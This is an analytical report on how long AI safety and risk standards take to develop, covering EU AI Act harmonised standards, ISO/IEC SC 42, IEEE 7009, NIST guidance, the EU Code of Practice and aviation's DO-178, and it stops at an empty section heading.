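Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and education, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to August 2028. The Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first duties would have applied. The regulation is part of a wider package, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on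 AI* also lists two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office.

The missing standards were one important reason for the delay. On 26 May 2025 the news service MLex reported that the Commission was considering whether to "stop the clock" on parts of the Act because of several developments, including the expected delays in JTC 21. In June Poland proposed pausing enforcement, and on 6 June the Commission said that it did not rule out a postponement. Under the Commission's formal proposal that November, the duties would have begun six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

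The timetable alone was a strong reason for the postponement. The boards' target of the fourth quarter of 2026 meant that CEN and CENELEC would deliver the standards after the first duties had begun, even if everything went well. Without the postponement, EN 18286 would have gained its legal effect ten weeks after providers had to comply, and providers would have had no cited standard for anything else in the Act.

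Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications", official rules that would stand in for missing standards. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it had no plans to write any, but could issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. That left the legislators to solve the problem by changing the dates.

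Companies still have less time to prepare than the new dates appear to allow. Pouget and colleagues say providers should ideally have a year between the arrival of the standards and the start of the legal duties. For the systems in sensitive areas, that year began on 2 December 2026. EN 18286 is the only cited standard known to have arrived before then, by about seven weeks.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

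Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees this work. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has held, and that people should therefore be able to see who writes them. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also claimed that a few large companies dominate the drafting.

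The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, and that the Court's reasoning therefore does not extend to drafts or minutes. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also objected to applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying the rules would exclude companies that build AI systems, which have much of the technical knowledge.

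On industry influence, the Commission cited a spring 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey drew 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, a good response rate, but the committee itself warns that the sample may not be representative. The number of experts is also weak evidence of who does the drafting, because a company can pay an expert to work on a standard full time, while a volunteer from a small charity may manage a few hours a week. In the Commission's favour, an organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

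On 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that its reply had clarified how it supervised the committee but had left the question of transparency open. She noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

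The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews their texts properly before approving them. But she suggested several ways the Commission could encourage the bodies to be more open, and published these suggestions on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

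More openness would also make delays easier to predict. Experts in JTC 21 are not allowed to discuss unfinished drafts in public, and CEN and CENELEC update their public project list irregularly, so its future dates may differ from the committee's own plans. In spring 2025, a company relying on official statements would have expected most of the standards within the year, but the committee's internal timeline already showed the second half of 2026.

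## International AI standards at ISO/IEC and IEEE

JTC 21 had to write the standards a law called for by a date the Commission had set. SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, mostly chooses its own subjects. It had approved 26 AI projects by September 2021, and ISO and IEC had published all 26 by June 2026.

SC 42's record on safety requirements is much weaker. Its main attempt to write them was still at the committee draft stage in June 2026, more than six years after it took up the subject. IEEE, the engineers' association, took seven years to produce the closest equivalent, and the published scope no longer includes a way to measure safety.

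### SC 42's first 26 projects

The best way to measure completion is to start from a list of projects made before their outcomes were known, such as the 2021 business plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. For each project since April 2018, the plan gives either the approval date or the meeting at which a working group took the project on. ISO's public catalogue shows what stage each project had reached by June 2026.

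The 26 projects consist of 15 full standards, four Technical Specifications and seven Technical Reports. The count excludes five documents on big data, which SC 42 inherited from another group, and a preliminary item on the data life cycle.

Twenty-five of the 26 appear in the catalogue under the same title or nearly the same one. The other, a guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems, was numbered 5471 in 2021. That number has since disappeared, but the catalogue contains published guidance on the same subject under the number 25058, in a series on software quality. SC 42 had already moved another project into that series, renumbering it from 5059 to 25059, so it almost certainly did the same with this one. Searching by number alone would have made it look like a failed project. The same mistake is possible with other projects. In October 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024)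 noted that project 25336 would become 42007.

A perfect record over 26 projects is compatible with some risk of failure. If one project in nine failed on average, all 26 would still succeed about 5% of the time. The projects also shared many experts and ran during the same few years, so they amount to fewer than 26 independent trials.

Some early failures could also be missing. Every project in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020) appears again in the 2021 plan, but neither plan would list a project that SC 42 approved in 2018 and dropped before September 2020. ISO's public records would not show such a project either, because the catalogue omits deleted projects and the monthly lists in *International Standards in process* cover new drafts, publications and withdrawn standards, but not cancelled projects.

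National standards bodies sometimes keep entries that ISO's catalogue lacks. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a list of the committee's work from the Latvian body LVS, includes two items missing from the 2026 catalogue, one on knowledge graphs and one on compressing neural networks. Both are labelled as new proposals, so they are probably failed proposals rather than cancelled projects.

There is no sign that SC 42 rescued any of the 26 by converting it to a lesser document, since the 2021 plan already listed the 11 specifications and reports in those categories. Planning them that way still helps explain the good record, because specifications and reports need less agreement than full standards. Some documents have since moved in the other direction, such as TS 4213, the specification on classifier performance, which SC 42 is now rewriting as a full standard.

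### How long the projects took

The table shows the documents most relevant to safety and risk, along with two others for comparison. Durations run from approval to publication.

| Document | Type | Approved | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22989, terms and concepts | Standard | April 2018 | 19 July 2022 | 51 |
| 23894, risk management | Standard | 13 February 2019 | 2023 | 47 to 59 |
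| 42001, management systems | Standard | 26 August 2020 | 18 December 2023 | 40 |
| 5338, life cycle processes | Standard | 19 August 2020 | December 2023 | 40 |
| TS 4213, classifier performance | Specification | 1 July 2020 | 2022 | 18 to 30 |
| TR 24029-1, robustness: overview | Report | October 2018 | March 2021 | 29 |
| 24029-2, robustness: formal methods | Standard | 11 June 2020 | By August 2024 | 51 at most |
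| 24029-3, robustness: statistical methods | Standard | By August 2024 | Past its enquiry vote in June 2026 | Open |
| TR 5469, functional safety | Report | April 2020 | 8 January 2024 | 45 |
| TS 22440, functional safety, three parts | Specification | 6 May 2024 | At committee draft in June 2026 | Open |

The ranges are there because only the year of publication is confirmed for some documents. The approval dates need some care too. (One line of the 2021 plan has the editor of 23894 starting in February 2018, two months before SC 42 first met. The date elsewhere in the plan, February 2019, must be the right one.)

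Of the 26 projects, 15 have at least a confirmed year of publication, and their median duration is between 40 and 45 months. The other 11 could move the median in either direction. ISO's average for standards published in 2002 was 3.6 years, or 43 months, so SC 42 has worked at about the normal speed for ISO. Young committees can look fast because their slower projects haven't finished yet, but that bias doesn't affect this median because no project in the cohort is still in progress.

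Reports took less time than full standards. The five reports with known dates took a median of 31 months, while the median for the nine full standards was between 41 and 53 months. A forecaster can therefore improve on the overall median just by knowing whether a project is a report or a full standard.

These durations exclude the study that came before approval. In October 2019, SC 42 set up an advisory group to prepare a justification study, which a committee needs before it can start a management-system standard. Counting from then, 42001 took 50 months instead of 40. In 2018, a study group spent about six months on trustworthiness before SC 42 took on the robustness overview and two other reports. A forecast made while a committee is still studying a subject should include this time.

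### Whether measurable documents take longer

The SC 42 dates only partly support the seemingly natural expectation that a committee will agree on vocabulary first, then on management processes, and much later on anything measurable.

The vocabulary standard, 22989, took 51 months, the longest of all the documents with an exact date, and ISO/IEC (2022) published it 19 weeks after its due date of 7 March 2022. It was one of SC 42's first two projects, and the pandemic moved meetings online halfway through. It also had to supply definitions for nearly everything else the committee was writing. That probably gave participants more reason to argue over the wording, since a definition accepted in 22989 would carry over into later standards.

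The two process standards with exact dates took 40 months each, and both had a lot of material to start from. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure and some of its text with ISO's other management-system standards. The life cycle standard, 5338, adapts two existing standards for software and systems engineering, according to its summary (ISO/IEC, 2023). The risk management guidance, 23894, took at least seven months longer than either. JTC 21 later declined to develop its own risk management standard jointly with ISO/IEC, a decision ETUC attributed to the specific European context.

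Apart from the reports, the fastest document was TS 4213, which took SC 42 at most 30 months. It covers how to measure the performance of a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories. The lower bar for a specification helped, but the experts also had statistical measures that researchers had used for decades.

The data quality series allows a closer comparison. SC 42 approved Part 2, which covers measures, five months after Part 1, which covers an overview and terminology. Both came out in 2024, so Part 2 could have taken anywhere from 17 months less than Part 1 to slightly longer, with no sign of a large delay.

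Robustness is a harder subject. A neural network is robust if small changes in its input or surroundings do not cause large errors. The first part of the standard, an overview, took 29 months. The second part, on how to use formal methods (mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour), may have taken as long as 51 months. The third part, on statistical tests, had only just been through its enquiry vote in June 2026, nearly eight years after work on the overview began. In August 2024 SC 42 was preparing a proposal for a further part on other kinds of AI algorithm, but that part does not appear in the 2026 catalogue.

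JTC 21's internal dashboard, which ETUC published in September 2024, includes a note that not much more content was available for the robustness overview because "this is the frontier of research at the moment". A committee could choose among established measures for classifiers, but it partly had to wait for researchers to develop measures for robustness.

Whether a settled method exists is therefore a better dividing line between quick and slow standards than whether the document involves measurement. On this view, a standard for reporting a medical classifier's error rate could be quick to develop, while a standard for showing that an AI agent will not evade its operators could take very long, even with an equally competent committee.

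The sample is too small to prove this. None of the 26 titles refers to a minimum level of safety for AI systems. The only cases with dates that involve actual safety requirements are IEEE 7009 and SC 42's functional safety work, TS 22440, which is unfinished. The three parts of TS 22440 started together and have moved together, so they count as one case.

### Functional safety at SC 42

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed, such as a sensor that stops a press before it closes on someone's hand. Engineers usually show that such a function is reliable by analysing how each component can fail. This is difficult with a neural network, because it can give a wrong answer even when no component has failed.

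SC 42 approved its first project on the subject in April 2020 and developed it with an IEC committee that deals with industrial control systems. The result was TR 5469, which ISO/IEC (2024) published on 8 January 2024. It describes risk factors and available methods for three situations:

- AI carries out the safety function itself.
- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that an AI system controls.
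- Engineers use AI to design a safety function.

TR 5469 took 45 months, longer than any other SC 42 report with a known date. It also took five months longer than 42001, although companies can be certified against 42001 and TR 5469 contains only information. Part of the reason may be that two committees had to comment on it. In 2021, SC 42 collected formal feedback on the draft from its own members and from the IEC committee.

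The requirements were left to a second project, TS 22440. On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC replaced that project with a three-part series covering requirements (Part 1), guidance (Part 2) and examples (Part 3). According to the proposal for the series, on the website of the British standards body BSI, the scope had not changed from the original document. The Serbian standards body's copy of the ISO/IEC record therefore lists the original project as abandoned on that date, with stage code 20.98. This purely administrative deletion is the only deletion of an SC 42 project documented in the records examined here.

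Splitting the document into three parts restarted its recorded development time. Work on the single document had probably begun in 2023, because ISO/IEC registered TS 22443, a project with a nearby number, in September of that year. By June 2026, 25 months had passed since the three parts were registered. SC 42 had by then been working on functional safety for 74 months, counting from the approval of TR 5469, and had not yet published a requirement.

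Progress since the split has been slow but steady. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian copy of the ISO/IEC record, and by June the other two parts had reached the same point. Since a comment period lasts at most 16 weeks, Part 3 took at least 19 months to reach a committee draft, even though the experts on TS 22440 could build on a finished report. ISO/IEC 42001 took no more than 13 months to reach that stage.

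All three parts must reach the approval stage by 6 May 2027 or head office will cancel them, because specifications cannot get an extension under the 2026 rules. From where they stood in June, they could meet that deadline, since only one formal vote remains after the committee draft. If the parts are published in early 2027, the first requirements will arrive nearly seven years after SC 42 took up the subject.

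### IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design

IEEE launched its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in 2016. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), a paper by members of one of the drafting groups, describes a set of standards projects numbered from P7000 upwards as a central part of the initiative. ("P" marks a project, and IEEE drops it on publication.) Most of the series deals with ethics in a broad sense, but P7009 deals with safety, specifically fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous systems. These limit the harm when something goes wrong, for instance by stopping a robot that loses its sensors.

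An IEEE project starts when the organisation approves an authorisation request, a form that sets out the project's scope and has an expiry date. The form for P7009, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), was approved on 15 June 2017 and was due to expire on 31 December 2021, which gave the group four and a half years. The board approved the finished standard on 20 May 2024, and IEEE published it on 5 July (IEEE, 2024). IEEE must therefore have extended the project at least once. The project took just over seven years from authorisation to publication, about twice the SC 42 median.

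The scope changed as well. The original version, still available on the European standards-tracking site StandICT.eu, included clear procedures for "measuring, testing, and certifying a system's ability to fail safely", a scale for grading systems from weak to strong, and instructions for improving those that did badly. The scope that IEEE (2024) published with the finished standard repeats the original almost word for word but leaves out the sentence containing these three items. It covers methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms, and a basis for regulators to use.

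The standard may still contain tests, since a scope is only a summary, but the group would have had good reason to mention a working scale if it had produced one. A likely explanation is that the experts could not agree on how to grade very different systems, such as a drone and a surgical robot, on the same scale. This fits the account by Ken Wallace, the group's final chair, who says in an introduction to its evidence base (Wallace, in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*) that the experts drew on published literature to develop the standard. That method organises existing knowledge, so it could not supply a measure that nobody had developed.

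IEEE 7009 still counts as finished, although a regulator who had been waiting since 2017 for a way to certify fail-safe systems might not consider it so. In completion rates, a standard that drops the hardest part of its scope counts the same as one that delivers all of it. Only a comparison of the first and last scopes shows the difference.

SC 42 handled the difficult material by publishing existing knowledge in a report and leaving the requirements to a second project. This produced something useful after 45 months and kept the requirements on the programme. IEEE kept to a single standard and narrowed it. Nothing came out of that project for seven years, and there is no clear sign that the missing part will return. The group's next project, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (P7009.1), instead covers how to intervene when a system in operation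 behaves abnormally. IEEE approved the project on 12 November 2024, and it was still open in January 2026.

### The rest of the P7000 series

The project may have taken seven years because the subject is difficult or because of how IEEE works. One project is not enough to tell which, but comparing it with the others in the series could show this if their durations were known.

At least three more have finished. *A Review of AI Life Cycle-related Standards to Address AI-enabled Medical Device* (Cepeda-Zapata, Loughran and colleagues) lists IEEE 7000 (ethical concerns in system design), 7001 (transparency) and 7003 (algorithmic bias) as published. IEEE 7003 was also slow. Just after 7009 came out, a mailing-list post signed "mu", by someone who had attended a few 7009 meetings, reported that 7003 was still in a comment response period. If that is right, 7003 came out after July 2024, around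 eight years after the series began.

These four finished standards are not enough to calculate the share of P7000 projects that were completed or the median time they took, because both require dates and outcomes for the whole series. IEEE keeps this information on a separate page for each project, and we have confirmed a complete set of dates only for 7009.

### The projects still open at SC 42

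SC 42's early record may be a poor guide to its current programme, which is much larger. In December 2020 ISO counted 22 SC 42 standards under development. By June 2026 the catalogue listed 49 open projects, including revisions and amendments, and 23 of those had not yet reached a committee draft.

Many of the new subjects are closer to what people now mean by AI safety. A specification on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, was newly registered in June 2026, as was a standard on what to include in AI incident reports. A specification on the risks of generative AI had reached the committee draft stage. The methods for most of these are still changing quickly, so the robustness series is probably a better precedent than the specification on classifiers.

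A few of the newer projects have known start dates, and all of them were still moving in June:

| Project | Registered | Stage in June 2026 | Age in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42102, methods and capabilities of AI systems | 23 August 2023 | Enquiry vote under way | 33 to 34 |
| TS 22443, societal and ethical concerns | 6 September 2023 | Final vote stage | 33 |
| 24970, logging | 15 March 2024 | Final draft | 27 |

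The logging standard is the youngest of the three and the furthest ahead of the usual pace. SC 42 is developing it jointly with JTC 21, which needs it for the AI Act, so a legal deadline may have helped. Its subject is also narrow. ISO/IEC describe it as covering the capabilities, requirements and information model for recording events in AI systems.

Even small changes take a long time. The vocabulary standard came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and SC 42 soon needed to add terms for generative AI. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) moved the amendment adding them to a 36-month schedule, with a target publication date of 26 October 2026. The enquiry vote had closed by June 2026. Even if the committee meets its target, the official vocabulary will have lacked those terms for more than four years.

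The new time limits also make the old completion record less useful. In September 2021, the vocabulary standard was at the enquiry stage 41 months after it started, and the risk management guidance had not reached that stage after 31 months. Under the 2026 rules, head office would have cancelled both unless SC 42 had obtained an extension. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably have needed one too, because voting on its final draft opened more than 37 months after the project was approved.

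## Faster documents written outside standards committees

SC 42 will need nearly seven years to publish its first functional safety requirements, even if all goes well. Governments that wanted documents sooner have instead assigned the writing to an agency, a panel of experts or AI companies. The writers collect comments, decide which to accept, and publish without a vote by national standards bodies.

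| Document | Who writes it | Start | Due | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US agency | July 2021 | 1 January 2023 | 26 January 2023 |
| Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the framework | NIST | October 2023 | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 |
| AI 800-1, on misuse of powerful models | US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST | October 2023 | 26 July 2024 | No, only two drafts |
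| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 13 independent experts | 30 September 2024 | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| First "zero draft", on documentation | NIST | March 2025 | No date | No, one draft |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Six AI companies | September 2026 | 31 January 2027 | Pending |

### NIST's risk framework

In a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST finished 25 days after the deadline, and 18 months after its first call for public input. SC 42's guidance on the same subject, ISO/IEC 23894, took at least 47 months.

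NIST had a small advantage in this comparison because its writers could use what the committees had already produced. NIST explains on its standards page that the framework takes international standards into account and cites them. The framework's definition of an AI system draws partly on SC 42's vocabulary standard, published six months earlier.

NIST also left the hardest question, how much risk to tolerate, to each organisation, while the AI Act leaves it to standards committees. The framework groups activities under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) but has no requirements that an auditor could certify a company against, and following it brings no presumption of conformity with EU law. Legislators can still give such a text legal weight later. A 2025 Texas law, for example, gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially comply with the Generative AI Profile.

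In October 2023, President Biden gave NIST 270 days to produce a set of AI publications. Miller's *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the release as "down-to-the-wire". *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the generative AI profile among three documents that NIST completed that day. NIST had therefore extended its framework to generative AI in nine months, while SC 42 was still working on the generative AI terms for its vocabulary.

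A government can also order changes to a document like this without asking anyone else. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. But the agency still has to make the changes. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an anonymous reference page and so a weak source, reports that no revised draft had appeared by April 2026.

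### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents. No harmonised standards existed for these duties, so the legislators provided for a Code of Practice that companies could use in the meantime. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it. About 1,000 participants could comment, but the chairs decided the wording.

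The Code's first draft appeared within seven weeks of the opening meeting, while JTC 21 took 39 months just to get all its projects into drafting. The Code still missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks.

Missing that date had no direct consequence, but the Act also set a second deadline, 2 August 2025. The companies' duties would start that day whether or not the Code was ready, and if it wasn't, the Commission could impose common rules of its own. The chairs finished the Code 23 days before the second deadline. This is only one case, but forecasters should probably give more weight to deadlines that have consequences than to those that don't.

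A company can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create the presumption of conformity that a cited harmonised standard would. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to obey the Act, so they gave up little more than a convenient way to show compliance. On a standards committee, Meta could have kept objecting through several rounds of drafting, and the text might have taken years longer.

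### AI 800-1

The US AI Safety Institute released the first draft of AI 800-1 on 26 July 2024, the deadline set by President Biden's executive order on AI. The draft describes voluntary practices for developers to identify, measure and reduce the risk of someone using a dual-use foundation model to cause serious harm. These are large general-purpose models that help with ordinary work but could also help someone do things like make a biological weapon.

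The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute had received comments from more than 70 experts. The new draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse, cybersecurity, and how to measure misuse risk. It also added guidance for developers of open models and for other companies in the supply chain.

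Commenting on the draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) accepted that one document could not cover every risk, but stressed that leaving out accidental harms should not discourage developers from working on them. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, called the first draft an important first step and praised its clarity about the difficulties, including how new the methods for evaluating safeguards are. SC 42 had a similar difficulty with robustness. A single agency can publish its best current advice anyway and revise it later.

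There is no public sign that NIST finalized or formally withdrew the second draft of AI 800-1. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of comments on 15 March 2025. A year later, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) still listed the second draft, but this is weak evidence because NIST had last edited the page in January 2025. By the 18-month test, AI 800-1 stalled in September 2026. NIST does not have to record that it has dropped a document, so abandoned guidance is even harder to count than abandoned ISO projects.

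The most likely cause is the change of government. The second draft came out five days before Donald Trump took office. Soon afterwards, Trump ordered senior officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced AI (Klare, 2026). In 2025 the commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) argues in an opinion piece that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk towards innovation, speed and competition. The priorities NIST listed for the centre in March 2026 fit that reading, since they were mostly about AI adoption, competition with China and protecting American AI (NIST, 2026).

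The centre now has a third name, which replaces "AI" with "super intelligence" because the administration uses that term for AI in general. The centre's mission still includes testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, the same areas as the appendices to AI 800-1, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

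The centre has also started new documents. In January 2026 it released a draft on benchmark tests, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. On 24 November it released another on "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). If this work covers part of what AI 800-1 was meant to cover, people searching for the old number won't find it.

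### Zero drafts

NIST has also tried to combine its own speed with the authority of a standards body. In March 2025 it launched a pilot in which it writes a nearly complete text, called a "zero draft", and submits it to a standards body as a proposal for a new project. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people kept asking NIST for standards on some subjects as soon as possible and also for a much wider range of experts to take part, two demands that are hard to meet together.

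The pilot covers two subjects. For each, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it before handing it over. The first zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers how developers should describe their models and datasets to the public. The second, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline in July 2026. It will give organisations a general approach to testing but will not focus on specific methods, the part committees have found hardest.

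The first full draft came more than 16 months after the pilot launched. Comments closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST has not announced a submission to any standards body. If it does submit the draft, the body's members will still have to approve a project, and NIST expects the text to change during the formal process.

A zero draft would probably save only a modest amount of time. If one had replaced all the work on ISO/IEC 42001 before its committee draft, it would have saved at most 13 months. NIST spent longer than that on its first draft, so a company waiting for the standard would have gained nothing. The standards body's own figures would still improve, as ISO's did when its projects began from more mature texts. A zero draft could also help a committee meet ISO's new 36-month limit, which may be its main practical value.

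### The White House framework and the January 2027 deadline

In 2026 the US government produced a document much faster by not publishing it. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump called for a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models", which the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes as models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Officials finished the framework in August, about two months later.

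Only selected companies would know the details of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*. While the framework is secret, outside researchers cannot check it for mistakes and standards committees cannot build on it.

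In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained no dates. On 3 December, each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each also agreed to have what the White House calls "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. Part of the purpose is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post.

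The companies have less than nine weeks from the December meeting to write these standards. They will probably all report that they met the date, since the announcement mentions no common text and each company apparently sets its own minimum, but meeting the date would not show that the standards are good. The auditors are due a month before the standards they might be expected to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have promised only to "aim" for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

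### Where the speed comes from, and its price

Answering comments explains little of why formal standards take longer than these documents. The AI Safety Institute took 18 weeks to produce a second draft after receiving comments on its first. JTC 21 took 23 weeks to bring EN 18286 from the end of its enquiry to adoption, and that period included 1,288 comments and a formal vote.

The gap is much wider in the time taken to reach a first complete draft. The Code's chairs had one in less than seven weeks and NIST had one for its framework in under eight months, while ISO/IEC 42001 may have needed 13 months. A few writers can draft a whole text before others react to it, while a working group has to negotiate as it writes.

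A deadline seems to matter about as much as a small group of writers. NIST controlled the text of its first zero draft but had no deadline, and the work went slowly. JTC 21 had a deadline but no single editor, and its first standard for the Act arrived more than 14 months late. The framework, the profile and the Code had both a deadline and a small group of writers, and none was more than ten weeks late. AI 800-1 is the exception. The institute met Biden's deadline with a draft, but then had no deadline for finishing it.

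Critics object that this approach rests on narrower agreement. People who comment on a NIST draft have no vote, and the same few groups often comment. Schuett, Williams and colleagues mention in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that their research institute, GovAI, had already answered two other NIST consultations that year. The criticism is fair, but committees have a similar problem because their experts are unpaid.

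The more serious drawback of these documents is that they are easy to withdraw. One election was probably enough to stop AI 800-1. No single government can withdraw an ISO/IEC standard, so a company that builds its procedures around ISO/IEC 42001 takes less risk. But a standard that is hard to withdraw is usually also hard to update, and durability is less valuable when the technology changes every few months.

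Of these documents, the Code offers the best tradeoff. It took nine months, anyone can read it, and its role in a binding law protects it from a policy change in one government office. The White House framework took even less time, but few people outside the companies involved can use it.

### The most capable models

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chapter requires companies to assess the risk that a model helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, manipulates people on a large scale, or escapes human control. Three other projects concern such models, but AI 800-1 is unfinished, the White House framework is secret and the January controls do not exist yet. NIST's risk framework and zero drafts cover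 AI in general.

No formal standard appears to deal specifically with these models. Companies that build them can obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but it is also open to companies that use AI for routine tasks such as sorting invoices. SC 42's specifications on generative AI risks and on red teaming are more relevant, but both were at an early stage in June 2026.

The Commission has asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems but not on general-purpose models, although the Act allows it to request those too. If the Commission adopted a request for general-purpose models in January 2027 and drafting took the average 3.1 years, the committee would finish in early 2030.

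## Aviation software, and the attempt to add machine learning

Aviation gives a reason to expect standards for the most capable AI models to take longer than average to write. Few companies build airliners, regulators must approve every design before it carries passengers, and engineers have had a standard for aircraft software since the early 1980s. A joint committee began work on a counterpart for machine learning in June 2019 and had still not published one by early December 2026.

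### DO-178 and its four versions

RTCA, a US non-profit organisation, publishes the software standard as DO-178. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12. Regulators accept the standard as one way to show that software is safe enough to fly. It is optional, but nearly every manufacturer uses it because arguing for a different method is slow and risky.

RTCA set up the first committee in 1980 and published DO-178 in January 1982. Work on DO-178A ran from 1983 to 1985, and work on DO-178B from 1989 to 1992. The committee for the current version, DO-178C, first met in March 2005, and RTCA approved the text in December 2011. The first two versions therefore took about two years each, the third about three, and the fourth nearly seven.

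More than 100 people attended a typical plenary meeting of the DO-178C committee, which had to deal with techniques that DO-178B, the 1992 version, barely covered. Engineers had begun to generate code from graphical models, write in object-oriented languages and prove properties of programs mathematically. They also relied more on software tools, whose errors could end up in an aircraft. But companies had built their procedures around DO-178B and did not want to replace them.

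The committee made only light changes to the core text and put the new material in separate documents. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2022* lists one each on tools, formal methods, object-oriented technology and model-based development. This protected the industry's investment, but the committee had to finish all the documents together.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised DO-178C in July 2013, 19 months after its publication. The agency had recognised the previous version, DO-178B, in January 1993, about six weeks after it came out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognised DO-178C in September 2013. The revision took eight and a half years from the committee's first meeting to acceptance by both regulators, even though the industry already agreed on the basic method.

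The next revision is a long way off. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), a working group started in 2024 to analyse feedback received since 2012 and look for possible updates.

### More evidence for worse failures

DO-178 requires more evidence when a software failure could cause more harm. Engineers first analyse the whole aircraft to work out what would happen if a function failed. The result determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Each objective is something the developer must demonstrate, such as that the code matches its design.

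| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
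| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C but takes much more work. At Level A, someone other than the author has to check 30 of the results, and the tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a decision with several conditions, that takes many more tests than running each line once.

Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not because it wears out, so this system does not assign it a failure rate. The evidence is instead meant to show that the developers looked for those mistakes as thoroughly as the danger warrants.

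### Why a trained network does not fit

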